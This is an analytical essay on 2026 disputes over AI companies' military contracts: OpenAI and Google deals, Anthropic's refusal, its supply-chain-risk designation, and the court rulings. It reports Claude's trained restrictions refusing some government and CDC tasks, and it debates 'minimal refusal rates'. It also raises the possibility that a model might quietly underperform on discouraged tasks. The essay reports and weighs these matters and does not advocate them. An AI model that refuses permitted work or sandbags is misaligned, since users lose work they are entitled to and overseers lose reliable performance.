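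Google signed a classified AI deal with the Pentagon in late April. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*, citing The Information, reports that the deal came to light hours after more than 560 employees had urged the company to refuse such work. According to Particle.news' *Google Strikes Pentagon Deal To Run Gemini on Classified Networks*, the two sides agreed that nobody should use the system to watch Americans en masse or to run autonomous weapons that no person oversees, but also that Google cannot veto lawful operational decisions. Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its own. In Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, calls the limits "aspirational language with no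 legal restrictions". A Google spokesperson told Axios that the company remains committed to the consensus against both uses "without appropriate human oversight".

A company can set a firmer limit by declining work, because it then doesn't have to rely on filters or on contract terms that lawyers could reinterpret. In February, after an internal ethics review, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI took part only to translate spoken commands into digital instructions, and xAI was the only frontier developer to bid for the contest's software as a whole. Declining work only prevents uses that need the company's engineers, though, and a general-purpose model has many uses that don't.

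xAI agreed in February to put Grok on classified systems, and Fortune (2026) counts it among the companies that accepted terms similar to Google's. Altman predicted that at least one rival, presumably xAI, would tell the Pentagon "We'll do whatever you want". That is a competitor's guess, and xAI may have limits it has not published. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* presumes that the other companies in the May announcement accepted OpenAI's terms, which is hard to square with the reports about Google's safety settings. Warren asked Hegseth for all eight texts and for an account of how xAI's February terms differed from them.

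### "Minimal refusal rates"

The records that the Pentagon released to The Intercept include an updated version of OpenAI's contract, numbered P00003. It provides for "OpenAI Mission Models", which are designed for national security and have "minimal refusal rates". In a separate document signed on 6 February, OpenAI and the government agreed to the contents of an expanded P00003.

OpenAI says that the document is an early draft, that it rejected the phrase, and that the final contract does not contain it. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and days later said that the document was not final. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received is marked as a draft. In the 27 February version, which covers classified networks, the government has blacked out all the text under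 the same heading about mission models.

The Pentagon almost certainly asked for a model that rarely refuses, but it is unclear whether OpenAI agreed to that wording. The lawyer has promised to provide the correct document but has not said when.

A military can have good reason to ask for a model that refuses few requests. The public version of ChatGPT declines to prioritise drone strikes on enemy fighters, which is sensible for the public but makes it useless to an air force for that task. Khlaaf takes a request for few refusals to mean "little or no safeguards", but it could also mean a model that refuses only unlawful requests. A tester could tell the two apart by giving the model several hundred plainly illegal orders, such as bombing a hospital that has no military use, and counting the refusals. Vincent reported that by September the Pentagon was deploying "military-tuned" frontier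 models, which might mean that they refuse less or just that they understand military jargon better.

### Walking away or blocking the request

Asked what would happen if the government broke the terms, OpenAI wrote that it could end the contract, "as with any contract", and that it did not expect to need to. Kat Duffy focuses on this answer in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations. She grants that OpenAI's technical limits are "not insignificant", but argues that the freedom to walk away is the only means of making the government comply. Anthropic had assumed it had the same freedom and had offered to help with a smooth handover, but the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk.

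Tillipman adds two objections. A company can end a contract only after it learns of the misuse, when the surveillance or the strike has already happened. The government may also refuse to give up the model. The Washington Post reported that if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready.

OpenAI says its technical controls enforce its limits. Because the models run in the cloud, the company can surround them with classifiers, programs that read requests and answers and flag or block forbidden ones. OpenAI says it can update the classifiers itself and verify independently that nobody has crossed its red lines. Engineers with security clearances help the government use the system, and cleared safety researchers stay involved. Tillipman, who is otherwise scathing about the deal, thinks the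 technical controls may be its most meaningful protection because they can prevent harm by blocking a request, without a lawsuit.

How well a classifier can enforce limits depends on the information it receives. A request to list every phone that spent the night near a location in Yemen differs from the same request for Ohio only in the coordinates, which a classifier can check unless another program has already replaced them with code numbers. Staff with security clearances might notice the pattern if the department shows them the project, but secrecy rules would stop them from telling the public.

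A filter strict enough to catch such cases will also block some lawful work. If staff send a million requests a day and the filter wrongly blocks one in ten thousand, it blocks a hundred legitimate requests every day. Most would be trivial, but one might come from the headquarters trying to rescue the pilot.

Tillipman asks which provision takes precedence if OpenAI's filter blocks something that "all lawful purposes" would permit. The published text does not settle this. Hegseth's strategy suggests that the Pentagon expects its permitted uses to take precedence over the filter, and Altman has said he hopes officials will work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". Trump's June order against suppliers' off switches and unapproved changes makes the conflict more acute, because a classifier that OpenAI updates at its own discretion looks very much like both. Either the department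 reads the order narrowly, or it has approved the filters, or OpenAI has less discretion than it had in February. Warren asked whether the contract's language had changed by May.

### Which elected officials

The Pentagon is right that a company should not decide how a democracy fights. But its argument, which rests on elections, supports letting Congress decide at least as much as the defence secretary. Duffy, who opposes the Pentagon in this dispute, agrees that a supplier's terms of service "cannot and should not" set the legal boundaries of AI in war, and wants legislators to draw them. In practice, OpenAI and the Pentagon negotiated their terms in a few days, and Altman later called the deal "rushed". They rewrote the surveillance clause after a weekend of protest, and Altman announced the change on social media. Warren, who sits on the Senate Armed Services Committee, was still asking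 for the contracts in July.

Until Congress acts, a supplier's red line is less than a veto over operations, because the military can still do the same thing with another company's model or one of its own. But this argument depends on how good the alternatives are. In February 2026, when the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its two exceptions, Claude was the only frontier model in use on the classified networks.

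## Anthropic's refusal and its consequences

A company's red line has a scope (the uses it rules out), a means of enforcement (what the company can do about a breach, such as blocking the request, withdrawing the model or suing) and a price (the business the company will give up to keep the line). Companies usually advertise the scope, but a customer who wants to cross the line will care more about enforcement. Anthropic's red lines were narrow, and it had hardly any means of enforcing them. The company still held to them, at a price it later estimated at billions of dollars.

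### What Anthropic ruled out

Anthropic wanted to bar the military from using Claude for mass domestic surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), the company said it supported every other lawful use of AI for national security. Its usage policy for Pentagon work already allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

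The exceptions are narrower than their names may suggest. A speaker at the Hoover Institution described the excluded weapons as ones that identify, track and kill a target with no human intervention. An officer who spends twenty seconds approving each name on a list that Claude has ranked is still intervening, so Anthropic would allow that use. It would not allow a commander to let Claude pick targets for a drone swarm and attack them without further approval. The surveillance exception protects only Americans, so the Pentagon could have used Claude to sort the phone records of millions of Iranians. It could also have used Claude to investigate one American named in a warrant.

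In June 2026, Bloomberg asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about the strike on the school in Minab. He said that Anthropic did not know whether Claude had played any part, but that such a use would not have violated its red lines. He was right by the company's definitions, since the school was abroad and there is no public evidence that a weapon selected it without a person's approval. Because the red lines are this narrow, preventing a similar strike would require a different safeguard.

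Anthropic gave two reasons for refusing, and better models could remove the first. It held that today's frontier models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and would endanger American troops and civilians. Its other reason was that mass surveillance violates fundamental rights, and a better model would make that violation worse. Amodei also gave the Pentagon a more technical reason, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

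Anthropic had almost no way to enforce either exception. Claude Gov, the version for national-security customers, came with a program that scored requests for risk, but the program could not block anything and Anthropic could not see the scores. The company also could not read the Pentagon's prompts or switch off a model after delivery. If an analyst had tried to use Claude Gov to profile a million Americans, the model's training would have been the only safeguard.

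### From a security clearance to an ultimatum

Anthropic began supporting American forces in June 2024 and was the first frontier developer to put models on the government's classified networks. The Pentagon's security agency vetted the company for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic the contract worth up to $200 million, with both exceptions still in force. The California court later noted that the department's records contained no supply-chain concern about the company until March 2026.

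The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two exceptions. From December, Amodei and Pentagon undersecretary Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language. The tone was respectful, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

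One of Anthropic's offers seems to have backfired. Michael later declared that, at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon could phone the company in real time to ask for an exception to a red line. Anthropic could see this as flexibility, but a commander under attack would have to ask a supplier for permission. Michael's complaint that Anthropic wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain" rests on that offer. The two sides could have avoided the problem by specifying the emergency exceptions in the contract beforehand.

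On 24 February 2026 Amodei met Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". But Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday, 27 February, to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government put its orders ahead of a company's other business, to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

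The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the designation implies that Claude is too dangerous to use, while invoking the Defense Production Act would imply that the department needs it. A department that depends on a supplier it distrusts has good reason to find another, but it makes little sense to force a suspected saboteur to keep supplying software. Hegseth never invoked the Act, so the courts did not have to decide whether it allows such an order.

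Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, but that the company "cannot in good conscience" grant the access requested. At 3:47 the next afternoon, before the deadline had passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade anyone who does business with the military to conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have forced Amazon, which rents computing power to both Anthropic and the military, to choose between them. OpenAI announced its own classified deal within hours.

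### The designation

After the announcement, Michael wrote a four-page memorandum on Monday, 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day. Anthropic received notice on 4 March but did not see the determination itself until 19 March, according to Anthropic's appeal brief (2026). By then the Pentagon's chief information officer had ordered Anthropic's products removed from all the department's systems within 180 days, a deadline that fell in early September.

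Michael said the risk had grown in stages as Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, asked for a role in approving operations, and became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Finally, he said, its leaders questioned the use of Claude during active operations. This apparently referred to the question an executive put to Palantir after the Venezuela raid. Michael also warned that the company could disable or alter the model during a battle.

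Michael's conduct two days later is hard to reconcile with the memorandum. On the morning of 4 March he emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model it was offering for cyber defence, and the Pentagon's National Security Agency reportedly began deploying it. Michael had objected to the company as a whole, so his objection applied to Mythos too, although an official could fairly distinguish finding flaws in software from finding targets, because a refusal in cyber defence would not lead to any deaths.

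The formal designation was also much narrower than Hegseth's post. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, by the law firm Wiley, reports that Justice Department lawyers conceded in court that defence contractors could keep using Claude for work unconnected with the Pentagon. The lawyers also conceded that, under one of the two laws Hegseth invoked, contractors with a general licence for Claude could use it to write software for a military system unless the department separately told them not to.

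### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws. Both laws let him exclude a supplier from sensitive computer systems, but only if he finds that no less drastic measure would be enough.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence law drafted in 2010 | Procurement security law of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
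| Feared conduct | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data theft or other manipulation |
| Chance for the supplier to respond first | Not in the statute | Yes, unless an urgent security interest justifies delay |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, by 2 votes to 1, 25 September 2026 |

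Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the section 3252 designation on 26 March, along with the orders that Trump and Hegseth had posted online. But the section 4713 designation stayed in force. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it while the case continued, although it called the legal questions "novel and difficult". MeriTalk reported that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage the supply of vital technology during a war. The Pentagon has since said that it no longer uses Anthropic's products.

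### Unlawful retaliation in California

In August, Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She relied mainly on the First Amendment, which forbids the government from punishing people for their speech. Anthropic had to prove that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for that response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

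Lin was not persuaded. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", and Michael had cited the company's dealings with the press as a reason for distrust. The restrictions had been in place for two years without complaint. Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of the company.

She also held that section 3252 did not apply to Anthropic, because Congress wrote it to deal with covert attacks on military systems, and a supplier that openly refuses a contract term is not an adversary planning sabotage. By then the government had stopped relying on its most alarming claim, that Anthropic could reach a deployed model, and it did not rebut the company's evidence to the contrary. Its lawyers warned instead that Anthropic might poison a future version. But the Pentagon tests each new version before using it, and the lawyers conceded that the technology was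 no riskier than any other "black box" model.

Hegseth had also failed to follow procedure. He did not tell Congress what less drastic measures he had considered. Pentagon rules require a risk assessment from the undersecretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote it instead. The government also conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic.

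Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from punishment, but it does not order the Pentagon to use Claude or stop it from lawfully ending its contracts with the company. Lin also rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

The best objection to Lin's reasoning concerns reliability. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief for the government in the Washington case, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is real even if Anthropic can't access a deployed model. Without refusing outright, a future version might do worse work on tasks that its training discourages, and a test might miss this. But the same could happen with any developer's model, and Lin found nothing to suggest that Anthropic was more likely to let it happen.

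### Lawful exclusion in Washington

The judges in Washington worried more about the technology. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Rao joined Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

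Much of the case depended on the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the 2018 law is aimed at hostile states and other bad actors, so a supplier counts as a risk only if it has bad intentions. Katsas disagreed, reading "manipulate" as skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" as declining to grant it. Neither requires malice, so the question was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", in a passage quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

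He then considered the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks that government users requested. A dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform when needed. Given the deference that courts owe the executive on national security, the majority found that these facts amply supported the exclusion.

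Katsas also rejected the constitutional claims. In his view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because the company refused an essential contract term, not because it campaigned for AI regulation. Anthropic had also received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision afterwards.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented over the meaning of the statute. She read "manipulate" alongside the nearby terms "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", considered the law's history, and concluded that Congress had meant "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor poses a certainty of manipulation, not just a risk, if it is willing and able to enforce a limit that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

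Suppose a company sells satellite pictures to the Pentagon under a licence that excludes images of hospitals, and its software blurs them. Nobody would call this sabotage, since the contract provides for the blur. Yet on Katsas's definitions the company could be a supply-chain risk, because it designed its product to deny a function. Henderson's reading avoids this result. Its weakness is that a tool that fails during a rescue does the same damage whether its maker was malicious or principled. But the Pentagon can respond to a principled supplier by buying from another company, without designating the first a supply-chain risk.

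### Why the courts disagreed

The wording of the two laws explains part of the difference. A judge could consistently hold that Anthropic is not "an adversary" under one law but is covered by "any person" under the other. The government made this argument in September, saying that Lin's ruling had no bearing on the case in Washington because the two designations were separate actions, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). Lin was also judging broader measures. A ban on all business with Anthropic looks far more like punishment than removing it from Pentagon systems does.

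The courts disagree on motive, though. Lin treated the press as the main reason, while Katsas treated the contract as the only one that mattered. Michael's memorandum supports both views, because he complained about the contract terms and about the press. Settling the question would require knowing what Hegseth would have done if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly.

The timing also doesn't settle whether the designation was meant to punish Anthropic. Lin relied on the two quiet years, but for most of that time the Pentagon had not asked Anthropic to drop the exceptions, so there was no refusal to react to. Hegseth threatened the designation on 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal, but by then Amodei had already published a long essay on AI abuses and given a newspaper interview, and the dispute was in the news. The online posts are better evidence of a wish to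 punish, because an official worried only about faulty software has no need to accuse its maker of "corporate virtue-signaling".

### Whether the exceptions affected any mission

On the day of the designation, Anthropic said that, to the best of its knowledge, its two exceptions had "not affected a single government mission to date". Seven months later, the D.C. Circuit found that restrictions in Claude had stopped government tasks. That finding mostly concerned limits other than the two exceptions.

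Anthropic was referring to the terms in its contract, while the D.C. Circuit was referring to restrictions that the company trains into Claude. Some of these restrictions block specific tasks, such as making biological or nuclear weapons. Others come from what Anthropic calls a constitution, written principles that it uses to train the model to weigh helpfulness against harm and respect values such as privacy.

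In California, government lawyers repeatedly cited a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), where Claude refused some staff requests. The staff were using the commercial version of Claude rather than Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with its partners to give the agency suitable access. The refusals did not involve Anthropic's red lines, because CDC staff were not conducting mass surveillance of Americans or building autonomous weapons.

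Both statements can therefore be true, but each is limited evidence. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, so it had little information behind the words "to the best of our knowledge". An analyst might have dropped a project because of the contract without telling the company. The court's finding shows that Claude sometimes refuses government work, as its competitors' models also do, but it does not show that either exception caused a refusal.

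The two kinds of limit could still overlap. A model trained to respect privacy might refuse to profile a million Americans even though no filter blocks the request. The Pentagon could reasonably want to know this before relying on the model.

The overseas operation is weaker evidence than the majority implied. Michael's own memorandum described that use as "clearly permitted" by the existing terms. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use, and nobody has identified any step the company took to stop it.

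### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, either by the same three judges or by the full D.C. Circuit. It argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even where there is no sign of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argues that Hegseth skipped the advance notice that Congress required.

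The court had apparently not decided by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample for a forecast, and none arose from the choice of a weapons supplier in wartime. If the full court agrees to rehear the case, it will ordinarily set aside the panel's judgment first, which would reopen the question of what "manipulate" means.

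### What the next company can expect

For now, a company that refuses the Pentagon can expect to lose the contract, and neither court would prevent that. Whether it also faces a designation depends largely on which law the defence secretary uses. Only the D.C. Circuit can review an exclusion under section 4713. A future secretary who has read both rulings would use that section, cite only the contract terms and avoid publicly accusing the company of arrogance. Lin's ruling would then do little to help the company.

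A cautious lawyer might advise the next company to put its limits in the contract, keep them out of the software and avoid the press. This would make the company safer, but the limits would be harder to enforce and the public would be less likely to hear of them. Katsas relied on Anthropic's practice of building restrictions into its product, so a company may face more legal risk for a filter that blocks mass surveillance than for a written promise that nobody can check. For example, a later secretary who found OpenAI's filters unreasonable could cite the September ruling.

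Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million, but the company estimated that the full set of measures would cut its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100 per cent. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner switched to a competitor's model for a non-military contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

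These are Anthropic's own figures, and the government pointed out that its revenue kept growing in the spring. Lin gave that growth little weight because her injunction was already protecting the company. Even so, a developer with many civilian customers can probably survive a designation. A start-up that earns most of its money from the Pentagon might not survive the months before a first hearing, so the threat alone may be enough to make it comply. Lawfare similarly argued soon after the designation that Hegseth did not need a sound legal case to "send a loud message to Anthropic's competitors".

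## Whether other suppliers cancel out one refusal

Anthropic paid heavily for its refusal, but the armed forces may simply have bought the same thing elsewhere. This is the replacement argument, the main support for the claim that no company can restrain military AI alone. It needs four premises:

1. Other suppliers exist.
2. Their models are good enough for the work.
3. They accept the terms that the first supplier refused.
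4. The customer can switch quickly.

The first is hard to dispute. In February Axios reported that three other leading labs were negotiating with the Pentagon, and by 1 May four companies that make models had agreements for classified networks. The Pentagon is also unlikely to run out of bidders, because it has a lot of money to attract newcomers. The Next Web puts its 2026 budget for AI and autonomy at $13.4 billion, and officials have requested $54.6 billion for a single autonomous-warfare group in 2027, though much of that would presumably buy drones.

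### Seven months to remove Claude

Swapping one model for another on a classified network takes minutes, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, but replacing everything built around the model takes much longer. Staff had learned which prompts worked well with Claude and had linked them into automated workflows. Developers had built parts of Maven with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so Palantir would have to rebuild some of its software, Air Force Times (2026) reported in March. The new models also needed security approval. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, said that certifying a substitute for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. Even on the unclassified GenAI.mil, ChatGPT arrived only after months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026).

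The Pentagon moved off Claude faster than Saunders expected. In mid-March its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving the Iran operations off Claude, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026) reported that the military still relied heavily on Claude inside Maven in late May. On 10 September undersecretary Emil Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved and that Maven had moved "months ago", according to Vincent. In October, about seven months after President Trump's order, the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

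Michael did not explain what the 90 per cent measured. It could be users, requests or separate programs, and the last tenth may have been the hardest to replace. Still, a department that had depended on one model for its classified work replaced it in well under a year.

Claude stayed in service throughout the change. American forces were still using it inside Maven when they went to war with Iran the day after Trump's order. If the 38 days in Stanley's count of targets start from the first day of the war, that campaign ended in early April, when the move away from Claude had barely begun. No public evidence suggests that the refusal delayed any strikes.

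That was possible because Anthropic refused new terms but did not withdraw the old model, which it could not have switched off anyway. The Claude case therefore shows how the Pentagon copes with a change of supplier when it has months of notice. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) describes an interview in which Michael recalled fearing a more abrupt disruption. After the Venezuela raid, he worried that the software might go down or refuse a request in the middle of the next operation.

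The next refusal will probably disrupt the military less. Michael wants every developer on "the same exact terms" because he needs redundancy. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports that US Cyber Command, which conducts the military's hacking operations and defends its networks, is building infrastructure that lets operators switch between models from different developers. Anthropic had leverage in February because the Pentagon had no alternative on its classified networks. When the company used that leverage, it gave officials a strong reason to prevent any supplier from having it again.

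### Whether the military lost any capability

In the spring, some people in the department thought the alternatives to Claude were worse. One IT contractor told Reuters, in a report carried by Air Force Times, that Claude was "the best" and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. An official said staff were again searching some large datasets by hand, with tools such as Excel. Developers expected to lose agents they had built, and a few people stalled, hoping the dispute would end. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), almost everyone in the negotiations except Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Anthropic's Dario Amodei thought Claude would have become the military's default model without the dispute.

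By September, however, Michael was saying that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok "way faster than both of them". Michael led the negotiations with Anthropic, so he has an interest in the replacement going well, just as contractors who built on Claude have an interest in saying it went badly. Users may also have compared a new ChatGPT with an old Claude, because the Pentagon was removing Claude and had little reason to install updates.

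The Pentagon's tests have not settled whether other suppliers can make up for one refusal. In early March, 25 heavy users of AI in five military commands began trying rival models on a separate platform. A senior official told Bloomberg that the users had objected less than expected, but would not share any measurements. User preference is also weak evidence of accuracy, since a fluent summary that leaves out a doubtful date can be more pleasant to read than one that includes it.

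Some temporary loss is likely even if the new models are just as good. Lauren Kahn, who co-wrote the aircraft-identification experiment on automation bias, told Scientific American that she worried about a slightly higher risk of such bias during the change. Models make different kinds of mistakes, so an officer who has learned to double-check Claude's place names may not notice that its successor gets dates wrong.

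So the military lost time, some custom tools and probably some hard-won familiarity. Nobody outside the department has shown a lasting loss.

AI suppliers are easy to replace except in cyber operations. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Pentagon's National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model in April, when only about 40 organisations had access to it. Curry (2026) wrote in June, in *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, that Anthropic engineers were reportedly helping the agency use it for offensive operations. It is unclear whether the Pentagon's October statement covers this work. Officials seem to have been slowest to drop Anthropic where its lead was greatest, although Michael expected rivals to match Mythos soon. The delay doesn't show that the red lines held, because Anthropic had never objected to cyber operations.

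### Which terms the replacements accepted

On the morning of 27 February, OpenAI looked as though it might refuse too. Sam Altman said his company shared Anthropic's red lines, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026). By that night OpenAI had accepted "all lawful purposes" with some limits, which it tightened after staff and customers protested. The third premise is therefore only partly true of OpenAI.

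One supplier's refusal may not help much once several models run on the same network. If OpenAI's filter blocks a request to profile a million Americans, an analyst can try the same request on Grok, whose limits, if any, are not public. A use stops altogether only if every supplier with a good enough model excludes it. OpenAI's terms can still shape what staff do with its model.

### What the refusal gained and what it cost

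Anthropic's refusal did change some things. The publicity helped win tighter surveillance terms from a competitor and prompted bills in Congress. Engineers at the Pentagon and Palantir spent months replacing a working model when they could have been adding new uses, which probably slowed the expansion a little. The dispute also revealed contract terms that would otherwise have stayed private.

But Anthropic objected to two uses and lost nearly all of its Pentagon work. Its replacements took over translation, logistics and target summaries, which Anthropic had no objection to doing. If a less careful firm now does that work, the refusal may have made the work more dangerous. Suppose the new model makes a serious error in 3 per cent of its target summaries and the old one made one in 2 per cent. At 340 targets a day, the officers checking them would have three or four more bad summaries to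 catch. Nobody has published the real error rates, so the new model could just as well make fewer errors than the old one.

Anthropic also gave up influence inside the Pentagon. OpenAI's engineers with security clearances can now warn military users against a bad idea before it becomes a project. Anthropic gave up the chance to train the model those users would use next. It did not lose a close view of how staff used Claude, because it could not see the Pentagon's prompts.

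*Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Michael has suggested the free market and talks with industry can deal with any harms from military AI. A market can restrain a buyer only if sellers are free to refuse. The supply-chain-risk designation made the consequences of refusing much worse.

A company may be right to refuse even when it knows a rival will step in. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who could take a job in a weapons laboratory. George opposes chemical and biological weapons, but if he declines, a more enthusiastic chemist will do the work. Williams thought that adding up the consequences misses the importance of George making the weapons himself. This is a good moral defence of Anthropic's refusal, but it doesn't make the refusal any more effective at restraining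 the military use of AI.

### Google in 2018 and Microsoft in 2025

In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against the company's work on Project Maven, and some threatened to resign. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, and for surveillance that violates international norms. Amazon and Microsoft took over the analysis of drone footage, according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026). Maven became the targeting system that more than 100,000 people now use. Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025 and signed its classified deal fourteen months later.

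The protest did not stop Maven, but Google, then one of the world's strongest AI developers, officially stayed out of weapons work for more than six years. No one can know how much further the Pentagon would have got with Google's help.

Microsoft's case concerned a foreign customer, the Israeli military intelligence unit known as Unit 8200. In August 2025 The Guardian, working with two Israeli outlets, reported that the unit was storing recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The company investigated, found evidence for parts of the report, and in September cut the unit off from some storage and AI services. According to The Guardian, the unit had moved the recordings within days of the first article and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Microsoft kept its other contracts with the Israeli military.

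Microsoft could enforce its decision in a way Anthropic could not, because the services ran on Microsoft's own computers. Yet its refusal was the easiest to get around, since one company's storage is much like another's. The unit needed days to move its recordings, while the Pentagon needed months to replace a model that users had adapted their habits and software to. A refusal probably causes the most delay when the product is hard to copy and the customer has built a lot on it.

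### The arithmetic of joint refusal

If one refusal is too weak, several companies might refuse together. Suppose five suppliers have good enough models and each refuses a certain use with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that all five refuse is *p*⁵, which is about 3 per cent if *p* is 0.5 and about 59 per cent if *p* is 0.9.

If only two models are good enough for the task, only two companies have to refuse, and the chances rise to 25 and 81 per cent. A use that needs the best model is therefore easier to block than one that any decent chatbot can handle.

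But companies' decisions are correlated, because they hire from the same small group of researchers, follow the same news and watch each other's contracts. Suppose there is an even chance that a shared standard on surveillance takes hold in the industry. If it does, each of the five companies refuses with probability 0.9, and if it doesn't, with probability 0.1. Each company still refuses half the time overall, but all five refuse together about 30 per cent of the time, nearly ten times as often as if they decided independently.

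The same pressure can also lead every company to sign. In this example, the chance that none of the five refuses also rises from 3 to 30 per cent. Fear can have this effect if each company expects the others to sign and does not want to be the one the Pentagon punishes. Rivalry can make joint refusal even less likely than the 3 per cent chance it would have if the companies decided independently, because one company's refusal can make the others keener to win the contract.

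A law that forbade the use would apply to every supplier at once. Each company would then almost certainly refuse, and none would have to worry about losing the work to a less scrupulous competitor.

### Letters, court briefs and resignations

In late February, employees at Google and OpenAI published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their leaders to "stand together" and keep refusing the Pentagon's demands on surveillance and autonomous killing, Engadget reported. They accused the government of dividing the companies through "fear that the other will give in", according to WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter*. OpenAI signed with the Pentagon while the letter was still collecting names, though that may not have meant giving in to those demands.

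Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned over the deal in March. She wrote that warrantless surveillance and lethal autonomy were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". Her resignation did not end the contract. OpenAI had already tightened the surveillance terms. That was the clearest concession employees helped win in 2026, though angry customers also deserve some of the credit.

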